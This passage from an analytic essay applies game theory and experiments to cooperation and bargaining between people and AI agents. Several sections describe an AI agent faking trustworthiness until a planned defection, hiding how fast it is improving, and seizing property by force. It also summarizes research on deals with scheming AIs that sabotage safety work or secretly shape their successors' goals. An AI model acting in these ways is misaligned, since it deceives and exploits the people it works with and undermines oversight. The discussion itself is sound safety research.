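Hauser and colleagues then recruited 436 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in pairs. Each pair received 100 tokens a round between them. They played at least 20 rounds, then had a 50% chance of another after each round. Players knew each other's endowment and productivity, and saw each other's contribution after every round. Of the 218 pairs, 203 finished. The table shows the average share of their endowment that players contributed over the first 20 rounds. The surplus is how much the pair's total payoff exceeded its endowment.

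| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Pairs | Player 1 gave | Player 2 gave | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 / 50 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 42 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Endowment inequality | 75 / 25 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 42 | 47.2% | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Productivity inequality | 50 / 50 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 40 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 / 25 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 39 | 73.4% | 73.8% | 55.1% |
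| Misaligned inequality | 25 / 75 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 40 | 62.9% | 39.7% | 23.1% |

When the richer player was also the more productive one (aligned inequality), pairs contributed 73.5% of their tokens, about as much as equals did. When the richer player was the less productive one (misaligned inequality), pairs contributed 45.5%. The simulations had predicted cooperation in the same three treatments where pairs cooperated most. Comparing surpluses overstates the difference, because full cooperation would have produced a surplus of 75% with aligned inequality but only 45% with misaligned inequality. Contribution rates are a fairer comparison, and they also differ by far more than chance would explain.

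The richer player's own payoff helps explain the result. If both players contributed everything rather than nothing, the richer one would gain 12.5 tokens a round with aligned inequality and 5 with endowment inequality, but lose 2.5 with misaligned inequality. With misaligned inequality, both would gain if each gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. The richer player would then end the round with 90 tokens and the poorer one with 40. Pairs did this in 12.4% of the rounds with misaligned inequality.

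In this treatment the players seem to have had different ideas of what returning a favour meant. The poorer player contributed at least the fraction that the partner had given in the previous round 85.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the richer player. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) analyses a similar ambiguity. When two players have the same costs and benefits, tit-for-tat gives them equal payoffs, which is also a fair division. If their costs and benefits differ, equal payoffs are no longer the same as gains in proportion to what each would get from full cooperation. An AI agent that matched a person token for token could claim to reciprocate, even though the person would have to give everything in return for a small part of the agent's income.

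People contributed nearly half their tokens even in the two treatments where most simulated players ended up defecting. Hauser and colleagues note that people dislike inequality and sometimes give up money to reduce it. An AI agent that cared only about its own payoff might behave more like the simulated players.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Hauser and colleagues cite a 2018 study by van Gerwen and colleagues in which it made no difference whether the better-endowed or the worse-endowed members of a team received training. They suggest this was because reciprocity had too little time to develop, since the teams played for six rounds and knew when the game would end, and because the instructions presented the training as a gift from an employer. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, a 2016 experiment with strong and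 weak players, both kinds cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones. For the strong players, this is what one would expect from the difference in leverage.

### Exit, force and change

In Hauser and colleagues' model, players cannot leave for a better partner or divide their income among several partnerships. In *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025), players take part in several public goods games at once and can spread their endowment among them or put it all into one. With this option, an agent could stay in a partnership with a person while moving most of its spending elsewhere. Choice can also benefit weaker players if it lets them avoid partners who mistreat them, a possibility Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) consider in *Avoiding the bullies*.

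The model also rules out theft. With endowments of 75 and 25 and equal productivities, the agent earns 5 more a round under full cooperation than under none. If it could seize the person's income without any loss to itself, it would gain 25 a round. The 3.6 limit therefore assumes that something protects the person's property, such as a court, an owner who controls the agent, or the person's ability to make theft not worthwhile. The players can also punish each other only by withholding contributions. Hauser and colleagues point out that sanctioning institutions could sustain cooperation between unequal partners, but that richer players may be better able to corrupt those institutions.

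Finally, endowments and productivities stay the same from round to round. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) relaxes a related assumption by letting unequal players vary their contributions over time. But in dealings between people and AI agents, the resources would probably change too. If the agent's endowment started equal to the person's and doubled every year, it would pass 3.6 times the person's in just under two years and 11.7 times in about three and a half. An agent that expected this might stop contributing sooner.

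## Defection when a partner's future value is declining

If people's help becomes less useful to AI agents as the agents improve, an agent can have reason to end the partnership while that help is still worth more to it than what it gives in return. This is end-game defection, in which a partner stops cooperating because too little future benefit remains.

### A partner worth a fifth less each round

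Suppose a person and an independent AI agent exchange help once a round. The person helps first, and the agent then decides whether to help back. Helping back lowers the agent's payoff by 2. The person's help raises it by 10 in round 0, and this benefit shrinks by 20% every round, so in round t it is 10 × 0.8ᵗ. The agent cares as much about later rounds as about the present one. If the agent ever fails to help back, the person stops helping for good.

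| Round | Worth of the person's help | Agent's net gain if it helps back | Net gains still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 17.611 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 11.611 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 7.211 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 3.12 | 4.091 |
| 4 | 4.096 | 2.096 | 1.995 |
| 5 | 3.277 | 1.277 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 2.621 | 0.621 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 2.097 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.678 | −0.322 | |

From round 8 on, the person's help is worth less than the 2 that the agent would give up for it, so the exchange is over. But the agent already does slightly better by defecting in round 4 than by reciprocating until the end. Once it has received that round's help, it can save 2 by giving nothing back, and it loses only 1.995 in total gains from rounds 5 to 7. Defecting in round 3 would be much worse, because the agent would lose 4.091 to save 2.

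If the person suspects nothing, the agent can do even better by returning help through round 6, then accepting the person's help in round 7 and giving nothing back. Counting from round 4, this earns it 6.09, compared with 4.10 for breaking off at once and 4.09 for returning help to the end. The agent would therefore keep returning help for three more rounds after it had lost its reason to do so to the end.

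### How the end reaches back to the start

Suppose the person loses 1 in each round they help and gains 5 in each round the agent helps. A person who can work out the agent's payoffs expects it not to return their help in round 7, so they don't help in that round. The agent then has no future help to lose in round 6, so it won't return help in that round either. The person foresees this and doesn't help in round 6. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the two never start helping each other. Game theorists call this backward induction. If the two had helped each other through round 7, the agent would have gained 25.6 and the person 32.

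Backward induction is usually applied to games with an agreed last round. It also applies to partners who will keep meeting forever if one partner's value is declining, because there is eventually a last round in which cooperating with that partner is worthwhile.

Selection can lead to the same result among players that don't reason. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations of strategies in games of fixed length. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it until it died out. A long period of cooperation therefore doesn't show that cooperation will last.

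### What halts the unravelling

Backward induction works only if both sides can foresee the last round. Suppose instead that the person's help keeps its full value of 10, but in each round there is a 20% chance that some new machine suddenly makes it worthless. Viewed from round 0, the expected value of the help in round t is the same 10 × 0.8ᵗ as before, but no round is known to be the last. As long as the help is still useful, the agent expects another 32 in net gains from future cooperation, far more than the 2 it would save by defecting. Cooperation can therefore survive sudden obsolescence at an unknown date, even though a gradual and predictable decline destroys it.

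Even slight uncertainty about when a partnership will end can make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on. But the agent has to share the uncertainty. If it could forecast much better than people when their help would lose its value, it could plan its exit while they still trusted it.

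Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that uncertainty about the other player's character can also sustain cooperation. Suppose the person thinks there is a chance p that the agent always returns help, perhaps because its developers trained it to. By helping in round 7, the person gives up 1 and gains 5 with probability p, so they help if p is above 1/5. A purely self-interested agent then has a reason to imitate one that always returns help. If it helps back in round 6, it gives up 2 but keeps the person's help in round 7, which is worth 2.097 to it. If it refuses, it reveals that it is self-interested. It therefore helps back through round 6 and defects in round 7.

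The person gets seven good rounds but can't learn from them which kind of agent they have, because both kinds behave identically until the last round.

A third remedy is to shrink the stakes. The agent could reduce its own help as the person's loses value. Let it return help that costs a fraction k of what the person's help is worth in that round. If the person's help is worth b now, stopping saves the agent kb and loses it (1 − k)b × (0.8 + 0.8² + …), which is 4(1 − k)b. Continuing is better whenever

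k < 0.8.

The 0.8 plays the same role as the continuation probability δ in the ordinary repeated game. With k = 0.2, as in round 0, the agent would never have a reason to stop.

The person might, though. If the agent's help shrinks by 20% a round while the person's effort stays the same, the 5 they receive falls to 0.84 by round 8, which is less than the 1 they put in. That creates a last round again, and cooperation unravels. Shrinking the exchange works indefinitely only if the person's effort falls too, for example because the agent asks for less and less of their time.

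The partners can also divide each exchange into small steps. If they split every round into ten parts, the agent can save only 0.2 by defecting, and cooperating to the end remains its better choice until the ninth part of round 6. There is still a last step, so strict backward induction applies. But the person risks only 0.1 at a time, and an agent that ignores tiny gains would keep cooperating almost to the end.

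### Experiments with people

Laboratory games usually keep the value of cooperation constant and fix the number of rounds instead. Players can also foresee a last round in these games, so they test the same reasoning. In Selten and Stoecker (1986), *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, 35 people each played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games, with a new anonymous opponent every game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. The average round in which they intended to defect moved earlier, from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

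Those averages are less reliable than they look. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017) point out that Selten and Stoecker inferred some of the intentions from players' comments, and that the set of players they counted changed from game to game. In 1993 James Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite trend. In two versions of their ten-round game, the average first defection came before round 2 at the start of the experiment and after round 5 by the end.

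Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran their own to find out why the results conflicted. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so their first defection often comes early. With practice, people settle on a threshold strategy, which means cooperating with a cooperative partner until a chosen round and defecting from then on. This delays the first defection. But they also learn to defect just before their partners do, which brings it forward. The average round of first defection can therefore move either way, depending on which kind of learning is faster.

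In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. Every game lasted four rounds for some students and eight for others. The temptation to defect also varied. In the mild version, the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator equalled the gain from both players cooperating instead of both defecting. In the harsh version, it was 2.5 times that gain.

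Cooperation was most common with eight rounds and the mild temptation. By the end of the experiment, almost 90% of players in that condition cooperated in the first round. But among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the round in which it most often collapsed came one round earlier for every ten games played. With four rounds and the harsh temptation, only about 20% of players cooperated in the first round in most of the games.

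Embrey and colleagues then estimated how each student learned and used those estimates to simulate many more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. Under the best conditions, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, though cooperation in every round was still slowly declining after 1,000 games. Under the other three sets of conditions, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10%. A thousand games is a lot for a student, but copies of an AI agent that pooled their experience might play that many quickly.

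The length of a game mattered mostly because longer games offered more to gain. Eight rounds with the harsh temptation and four with the mild one led to similar first-round cooperation, between 40% and 60% for most of the experiment. In both, opening with cooperation is worthwhile only if a player thinks the partner is at least about 40% likely to cooperate in return. People therefore seem to cooperate at first because the possible gain justifies the risk, not because eight rounds are too many to reason through. If so, an AI agent's greater reasoning power need not stop it from cooperating at first, though it might make cooperation unravel faster. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, pairs of people deciding as a team defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster.

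Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the effect of an uncertain end. He had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas whose length was either fixed or decided by a four-sided die rolled after every round. The games of uncertain length had the same expected number of rounds as the fixed ones. Leaving out the first three games of each kind, in which players were still learning, cooperation was as follows:

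| Expected rounds | Round | Fixed length | Ended by the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13.3% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

In the last round of four-round games, players knew they would not meet again, and they cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. In games of the same expected length where a die roll decided whether play continued, players in round 4 still had a three-in-four chance of another round. With experience, cooperation fell in the four-round games, from 31.6% in the first game to 20.8% in the tenth, and rose in the die-roll games, from 40.4% to 45.8%.

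Players also responded to the size of the payoffs. When each round had an even chance of being the last, defecting on a cooperator gained 35 points in one version of the game and 25 in the other. In both, the defector could expect to lose 30 points later if the partner stopped cooperating. Both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the first version and 18.8% in the second. Mutual cooperation was thus much more common when the expected loss from defecting exceeded the immediate gain, but it was still uncommon.

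Evidence is mixed on whether doubt about a partner's character increases cooperation. Andreoni and Miller told some players that they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and these players cooperated most, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts. But in a 2015 experiment by James Cox and colleagues, players who saw a partner's earlier choices cooperated more than players who did not, even though seeing those choices should have removed much of the doubt.

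Some people may keep cooperating even when defecting would earn them more. Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players began defecting earlier in each game during the first week, but the timing mostly stabilized after that. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this substantially reduced their earnings. An agent willing to defect first would do well against such players, but a population with many agents like them could keep cooperating for a long time.

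Evidence also supports small steps. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea compared ordinary eight-round games with games in which players could change their move at any moment, and found much more cooperation in the second kind. A defector in those games gains only until the partner reacts, which may take a second or two. AI agents could react even faster, and people who dealt with them through automatic systems might withdraw their help almost as quickly.

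### Language models and the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments. In six of them, the models played alongside ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, with 24 players in all. The seventh had 20 players, most of them language models. Each tournament had five phases, and the better-scoring strategies multiplied from one phase to the next. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned 0. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round.

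With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round if the partner never forgives. Cooperation therefore pays when the chance of another round is above 1/2. The chance of ending was 10% or 25% in most tournaments, which left cooperation worthwhile, but 75% in one, which did not. These were the cooperation rates of the more advanced models:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
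|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini followed the threshold closely, while GPT-4o mini ignored it. In the harshest tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. The older models Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar difference. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the seventh tournament, which had a 10% chance of ending. It cooperated 95.8% of the time and was the most willing to forgive.

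The models wrote a reason for each move and often mentioned how long the match might last. Gemini once justified defecting against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat by citing the 25% chance that the match would end, although a 75% chance of continuing makes cooperation the better policy against such a player.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. The models were also small, and companies have replaced them several times since. Newer models might well respond differently to the horizon.

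A bigger difficulty is that the prompt told every model to maximise its total score, so a model that defects in a short game is following instructions, and one that cooperates may be following them badly. The points also gave the models nothing they could use or lose. The results suggest that training can leave one model sensitive to how long a game will last and another not, which would matter if agents ever acted on their own behalf. But they are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a partner of declining value when its own money, computing power or freedom was at stake. A better test would give an agent a budget to keep over weeks of real work and reduce one partner's contribution without telling the agent.

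### The rising side's promises

In the cases so far, a person who foresees defection can only stop helping. People may also be able to shut AI agents down or cut off their hardware, and that power may decline along with the value of people's help. International relations scholars have studied a similar situation between states. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may end up in a costly conflict because they hide information from each other, are fighting over something they can't divide, or can't commit to keeping an agreement. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris apply these reasons to humans and AIs in *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

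The inability to commit does the most harm when power is shifting. Suppose a resource is worth 100 in total to whoever controls it, 20 before a group of AI agents grows stronger and 80 afterwards. If humans act against the agents now, they have a 70% chance of winning the whole 100, and each side loses 10 in the struggle. Acting now therefore has an expected value of 60 for the humans and 20 for the agents. If the humans wait, their chance of winning falls to 20%, and a struggle over the remaining 80 would be worth only 6 to them.

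Any lasting division that gave the humans between 60 and 80 would be better for both sides than a struggle. But once the agents were stronger, they would have no reason to leave the humans more than 6. Even if the agents handed over all 20 in the meantime, the humans would end up with 26. So the humans do better to act early, even though both sides know a lasting deal would be better and neither has misjudged the other.

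If the humans' chance of winning fell only from 70% to 65%, waiting would be worth up to 62, and an offer from the agents could persuade them not to act. Slow change therefore gives the two sides more room to adjust than a sudden jump in ability does.

An agent that understood this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving, and people would then have a reason to act on suspicion alone. People are also less united than the example assumes. A firm that shut down its agents would lose their work, while everyone would share the benefit, so humans might fail to act early even when doing so was in their common interest.

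### Deals made while humans still have something to offer

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose making deals with "early schemers". A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them, and an early one has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI would agree to reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knew about. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation to spend on the AI's behalf, as long as the spending harmed nobody.

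The timing of a deal matters because the AI gives up more by accepting once it has a better chance of taking control. Suppose full control is worth 100 to it. With a 1% chance of getting control, rebelling is worth at most 1, so a promised payment of 5 is better if the AI thinks people are more than 20% likely to pay. With a 50% chance, it would refuse anything below 50, even if it trusted people completely. But an AI that valued each further gain less than the last might settle for much less, so some later deals could still work.

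An early AI is also a partner of declining value. Its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may not share its goals. Redwood Research considers whether the early AI could rely on its successor instead of humans. The successor might happen to have the same goals, it might reward the early AI for helping it gain power, or the early AI might secretly shape its goals during training. Redwood Research doubts that any of these would generally be a better option than a deal with humans, who already exist and can make an explicit agreement.

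Humans, rather than the AI, would have the opportunity to cheat, because the AI might be obsolete and unable to retaliate by the time payment fell due. Holding most of the payment in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side would lengthen the wait. The foundation is meant to help, since its trustees would have a duty to serve the AI's interests, but the AI would have to trust them more than the company that built it. Laws that bound the trustees would also help, but AIs are not legal persons, and existing law offers little to build on.

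Paying AIs immediately for help that people can check would give humans a record of keeping their word. Offering more to make up for an AI's doubt works only up to a point, because an implausibly generous promise is harder to believe. Developers also often tell AIs false things in tests and prompts, and an AI that knows this has reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Redwood Research suggests that companies adopt a marker only they can produce and never lie to an AI when the marker is present.

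Negotiation puts the AI at a disadvantage. Discussion of Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (August 2025) raised the problem that humans can wipe an AI's memory and rerun the conversation, knowing what it was willing to reveal. Humans would have to promise before the talks not to exploit what the AI disclosed, and the AI would have little way of checking that promise. The AI must also be able to keep a bargain in conversations where it does not remember making it, perhaps because the developer has trained it on documents about the deal. Some AIs that were never scheming might claim payment, so Redwood Research would pay only if the AI had been scheming and could help.

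An AI's own reasons to keep a deal depend on what it still expects to gain. A payment held in escrow gives it a stake in a future in which humans remain in control, because they could then pay it. Like the remaining net gains in the worked example, that stake has to be worth more to the AI, after allowing for doubt about payment, than whatever it could gain by breaking the deal. If the AI's chance of taking over rose, the same payment might no longer be enough.

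Deals are harder to secure when humans help now and a powerful AI reciprocates later. Once the AI no longer needed humans, the exchange itself would give it no reason to do its part, though it might have a reputation to protect with others. People could accept the risk if they had verified that the AI was built to keep its word, but verifying that would take nearly the same tools as building an AI they could trust. They could also keep an asset that the AI could not take by force, and release it only as the AI did its part.

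*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify over trying to make humans' long-term promises more credible. Similarly, people who doubted an AI's long-term promises could ask for payment in things they would keep after the balance of power shifted, such as repairs to insecure software or research they could verify, rather than a share of wealth the AI had yet to create, which would still depend on the AI keeping its promise.

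## Outside options and the bargaining position of humans

People who wanted payment in things they could keep would still have to decide how much to ask for. That depends on each side's outside option, the best it could get by dealing with someone else or with no one. An AI agent with a good outside option can demand more from a person, and if that option is good enough, the agent won't deal with the person at all.

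### Being chosen, and on what terms

Suppose a person and an independent AI agent can make 10 together. Let v_A be the agent's outside option and v_H the person's. Both can gain from a deal only if

v_A + v_H < 10.

Otherwise the agent has no reason to choose the person. If the condition holds, any division that gives the agent more than v_A and the person more than v_H is better for both than no deal, so the agent's share could be anywhere between v_A and 10 − v_H.

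Say the agent could get 7 by working with another AI, while the person has no alternative. If the agent and the person work together, they get 3 more in total than they could apart. A common prediction is that each side gets its outside option plus half of the gain, so the agent gets 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 and the person gets 1.5.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this approach naive. When they analysed bargaining as a strategic game, outside options made no difference to the deal unless a bargainer would really go elsewhere. Economists call this the outside option principle. Suppose an agent and a person are equally patient and take turns making offers. They would normally split 10 equally. If the agent's alternative is worth 4, it would lose 1 by leaving, so the person can ignore a threat to leave. If the alternative is worth 7, the agent would gain by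 leaving, so the person must offer 7 to keep it, but no more, and is left with 3.

| Agent's outside option | Person's share under the outside option principle | Person's share if the gain is split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the outside option principle, improvements in the agent's alternative don't affect the person until that alternative is worth more than 5. After that, the person loses 1 for every 1 the alternative gains. Once the alternative reaches 10, there is nothing to share on either view.

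Binmore and colleagues found that the principle predicted the results of their experiment better than the conventional formula did. But people don't follow it exactly. In laboratory experiments where they bargain freely, they often split the money equally, sometimes even when one of them would have earned more by walking away. When one player makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject, each asks for more as their own alternative improves, and deals fail more often if the alternatives are very unequal. A person who found an offer of 1.5 out of 10 insulting might refuse it and end up with nothing.

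The equal split of the gain fits better when the agent benefits from its alternative while the two are still bargaining. An AI agent could use the computing power it had set aside for the job on other work until the two agreed. The person might have no income in the meantime. Delay would then be much worse for the person, whose share would fall even if the agent never intended to leave.

People get the worst terms when the agent can make a single offer and refuse to discuss it, as a large company does when it posts the same contract for millions of users. The agent then only needs to offer slightly more than the person's outside option, v_H. A person with no alternative would get almost nothing, even if the agent had no alternative either.

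### Partners that can be copied

A good human partner can work with only a limited number of others. An engineer who is better than you at your job can take only one job, so other employers still need you. Once developers have trained an excellent AI, however, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Every AI agent that might have dealt with a person can then work with a copy instead, which improves the AI side's outside option across the whole market.

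Suppose an agent makes 12 when it works with a copy of such an AI, and the copy costs k to run. If copies compete for work, their price falls to about k, so the agent's outside option is 12 − k. The most a person can get from the agent is therefore

10 − (12 − k) = k − 2.

With k = 5, the agent can get 7 elsewhere, so the person can get at most 3, as in the example above. With k = 2, the person can get nothing. This is the same ceiling on wages as in the section on what humans could supply, but here the copy is also a better partner, so the person becomes useless to the agent before copies are free.

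If agents are easy to copy, people also have more of them to choose from. If one agent offers a person 1.5, another agent with the same alternative of 7 would still gain by offering 2, and a third by offering 2.5. As long as the agents who want this help outnumber the people who can give it, the person can expect to get nearly all of the 3. Copying therefore reduces the value people add but can increase the share of it they keep.

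This depends on the copies competing. If a single owner ran a thousand of them, or if they shared a goal and coordinated, they could all offer 1.5 and the person would have no better alternative. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than rival human employers, since each could predict the others' offers.

### What people could do to improve their terms

People could bargain together. Suppose an agent needs one person for a job that either of two people can do. Each would rather accept a little less than lose the work, so they bid their pay down towards what they could get without the agent. If they agree to ask for the same terms and share the proceeds, they can hold out for as much as 3. But if they ask for 4, the agent is better off with its alternative of 7, because their agreement doesn't stop machines from undercutting them.

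People could also own things that the agent can't get elsewhere. If a person owns the only site with a suitable power connection, the agent might make just 2 without it, however good its AI partners are. The person could then expect 5 under the outside option principle. A better machine can replace a worker, but it doesn't create a second site and may make the existing one more valuable. This helps only people who own such things, and only while the agent needs their permission to use them.

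A third option is for people to deal with each other. If two people can make 4 together, each can expect 2 without any AI, so neither need accept less than 2 from an agent. If an agent's alternative rose to 9, its outside option and the person's would add up to 11, more than they could make together, and both would do better apart. Like Restrepo's zone without AI, this option disappears if AI systems take the land and energy that people need to produce anything.

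### Monkeys with apple boxes

Biologists have tested whether animals get worse terms when competitors appear and better terms when they have other partners to choose from. In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers* (2009), Cécile Fruteau and colleagues studied two groups of free-ranging vervet monkeys in South Africa. Vervets return favours largely by grooming, and low-ranking females usually groom others much more than they are groomed.

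After seven months of observation, the researchers put out a container holding five pieces of apple. They trained one low-ranking female in each group to touch the lid, and opened it by remote control when she did (Yong, 2009, *Monkeynomics*). They recorded her grooming over the next hour and found that other monkeys now groomed her far more than she groomed them. Later they added a container that only a second low-ranking female could open. The second female began to receive more grooming, and the first female's grooming ratio fell about halfway back to where it had started, according to *Vervet monkeys*, a web page on the project by Ronald Noë, one of the researchers.

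Competition is one explanation, but the monkeys may simply have given half as much in return for half the apple. Yong reports that the researchers divided the apple between the two containers, so the first female supplied less food than before. Because the group could eat from both containers, neither female could fully replace the other. An AI agent that needed only one of two available inspectors would be in a stronger position than the vervets were. The study also had only four providers, so differences between individual females could have affected the size of the change.

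### Wasps with somewhere else to go

Paper wasps give clearer evidence of what happens when the weaker side's alternatives improve. In southern Spain, groups of females build nests on cactus hedges each spring. The dominant female lays most of the eggs, while subordinates help raise the young. A subordinate may inherit the nest if the dominant dies, but foraging makes her more likely to die first. She therefore benefits from foraging less, while the dominant benefits if she forages more.

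In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, Grinsted and Field (2017) followed 43 undisturbed nests across nine sections of hedge. They left three sections unchanged. In three others, they removed other nests and their residents, usually half to three-quarters of all the nests in the section, which freed nesting sites. In the last three, they did the same but released one female from each removed nest, so there were spare wasps as well as spare nesting sites. They then checked how often subordinates on the undisturbed nests were away foraging.

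Where the researchers had released spare females, subordinates foraged less than in the unchanged sections (P = 0.001) and brought back fewer balls of food. Where the researchers had only removed nests, subordinates foraged slightly less, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.23). Females who nest alone rarely succeed, so a free place is of little use to a wasp without a partner. Of the released females whose choices the researchers recorded, 18 started new nests and 9 joined the nests under study. Grinsted and Field conclude that the dominants had to accept less work because their subordinates could find partners elsewhere.

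Nobody observed the bargaining, and the researchers don't know how the wasps learned that their options had improved. The experiment was also small, with three sections for each treatment, and one of the sections where they removed only nests started with just five. But fewer neighbours and less competition for prey probably don't explain the result, because the number of nests fell just as much in the sections where foraging hardly changed.

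Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Biological markets in cooperative breeders*, also measured how good the alternatives were. They waited for a new female to join each of 32 nests, then removed the nest and everyone on it except her. They later found 25 of the 32 newcomers on other nests, 18 of them on established ones, and only one had clearly started a nest alone. The newcomers had about the same rank and number of sisters in their second groups as others had in their first. When the researchers instead removed the newcomers from 16 nests, those nests didn't attract enough further joiners to replace them.

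The wasps were in a strong position because they could replace a group more easily than the group could replace them. A person dealing with AI agents would have the same advantage only while there were few good substitutes for their help. The experiment also suggests that free resources do little for people's bargaining position unless they have other people to use them with.

### When strong partners share equally

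Even when the stronger side can choose its partners, it need not take most of what they produce together, as Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard showed in 2011. In their model, one partner, chosen at random each time, proposes how to divide a benefit, and the other accepts or looks for somebody else. If people lose nothing by looking, everyone can expect half on average from the next meeting, so nobody accepts less than half now.

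That result relies on everyone having the same prospects. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, dropped this assumption by dividing the population into strong and weak individuals. When the two kinds met, the strong one made the proposal. Offers and minimum demands evolved over thousands of generations. Strong individuals still came to offer the weak close to half when changing partners was easy, but very little when it was hard.

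A short calculation shows why. Let x be the fraction of the population that is weak, and let d be the fraction of a weak individual's expected payoff that is still there after a refusal. A weak individual who meets another weak one gets half on average. One who meets a strong individual gets only what refusing would be worth. So the expected payoff G satisfies

G = x/2 + (1 − x)dG,

and the strong offer dG. As a share of the benefit, the offer is:

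| Expected payoff that survives a refusal | Half the population weak | One in twenty weak |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 42% |
| 90% | 41% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |

Weak individuals do well because they can wait for a weak partner. As long as they lose little by waiting, a strong individual has to offer them as much as another weak one would, even when weak individuals are rare.

Humans dealing with more capable AI agents would meet some of these conditions better than others. There are billions of people, so another human partner is easy to find. But Debove and colleagues assume that two weak individuals produce as much together as a weak and a strong one. If two people can make only 4 together and a person and an AI can make 10, the person's share approaches 2 as the loss from waiting for another partner shrinks, rather than an equal split of 5. They offer a similar explanation for why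 the strong take more in other species, where a strong partner usually brings benefits that weak animals could not produce on their own.

In a later model by Debove, Baumard and André (*On the evolutionary origins of equity*, 2017), individuals who could choose partners evolved to divide what they produced in proportion to what each had contributed. By that standard, a person who contributed a twentieth of the value could expect a twentieth of it. Experiments and other models suggest that partner choice leads to equal shares only when the partners' outside options are equal.

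Partner choice can even widen an existing gap in resources. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 336 people played a repeated public goods game in groups of eight. Some players had more to spend than others, and some produced more with what they spent, so they differed in how attractive they were as partners.

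People's sense of fairness may not fully match these models. DeScioli (2013), a psychologist, objected that people often don't accept competitive market prices as fair, as they would if supply and demand determined their sense of fairness. An AI agent that learned fairness from people might therefore offer more than it needs to, at least until less generous competitors outgrow it.

### Taking instead of trading

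So far we have assumed that each side can walk away and keep what it has. Comparative advantage depends on the same assumption, because it shows that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, pointed out in 2024 that it doesn't show that trading is better than killing the other party and taking its property.

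Force can be treated as another outside option. Suppose a person has land that is worth 8 to an AI agent, and the two can make 10 if the person also works on it. If the agent would lose 0.5 by seizing the land, the option to seize it raises the agent's outside option from 7 to 7.5 and lowers the person's largest possible share from 3 to 2.5.

The person's alternative to a deal also gets worse. Left alone, the person could make 2 by living off the land. If refusing a deal means losing the land, refusing is worth 0. A deal that gave the person 0.5 would then be better than refusing, but the person would be much worse off than if the agent had never come. An observer who counted only transactions might mistake this for an ordinary market.

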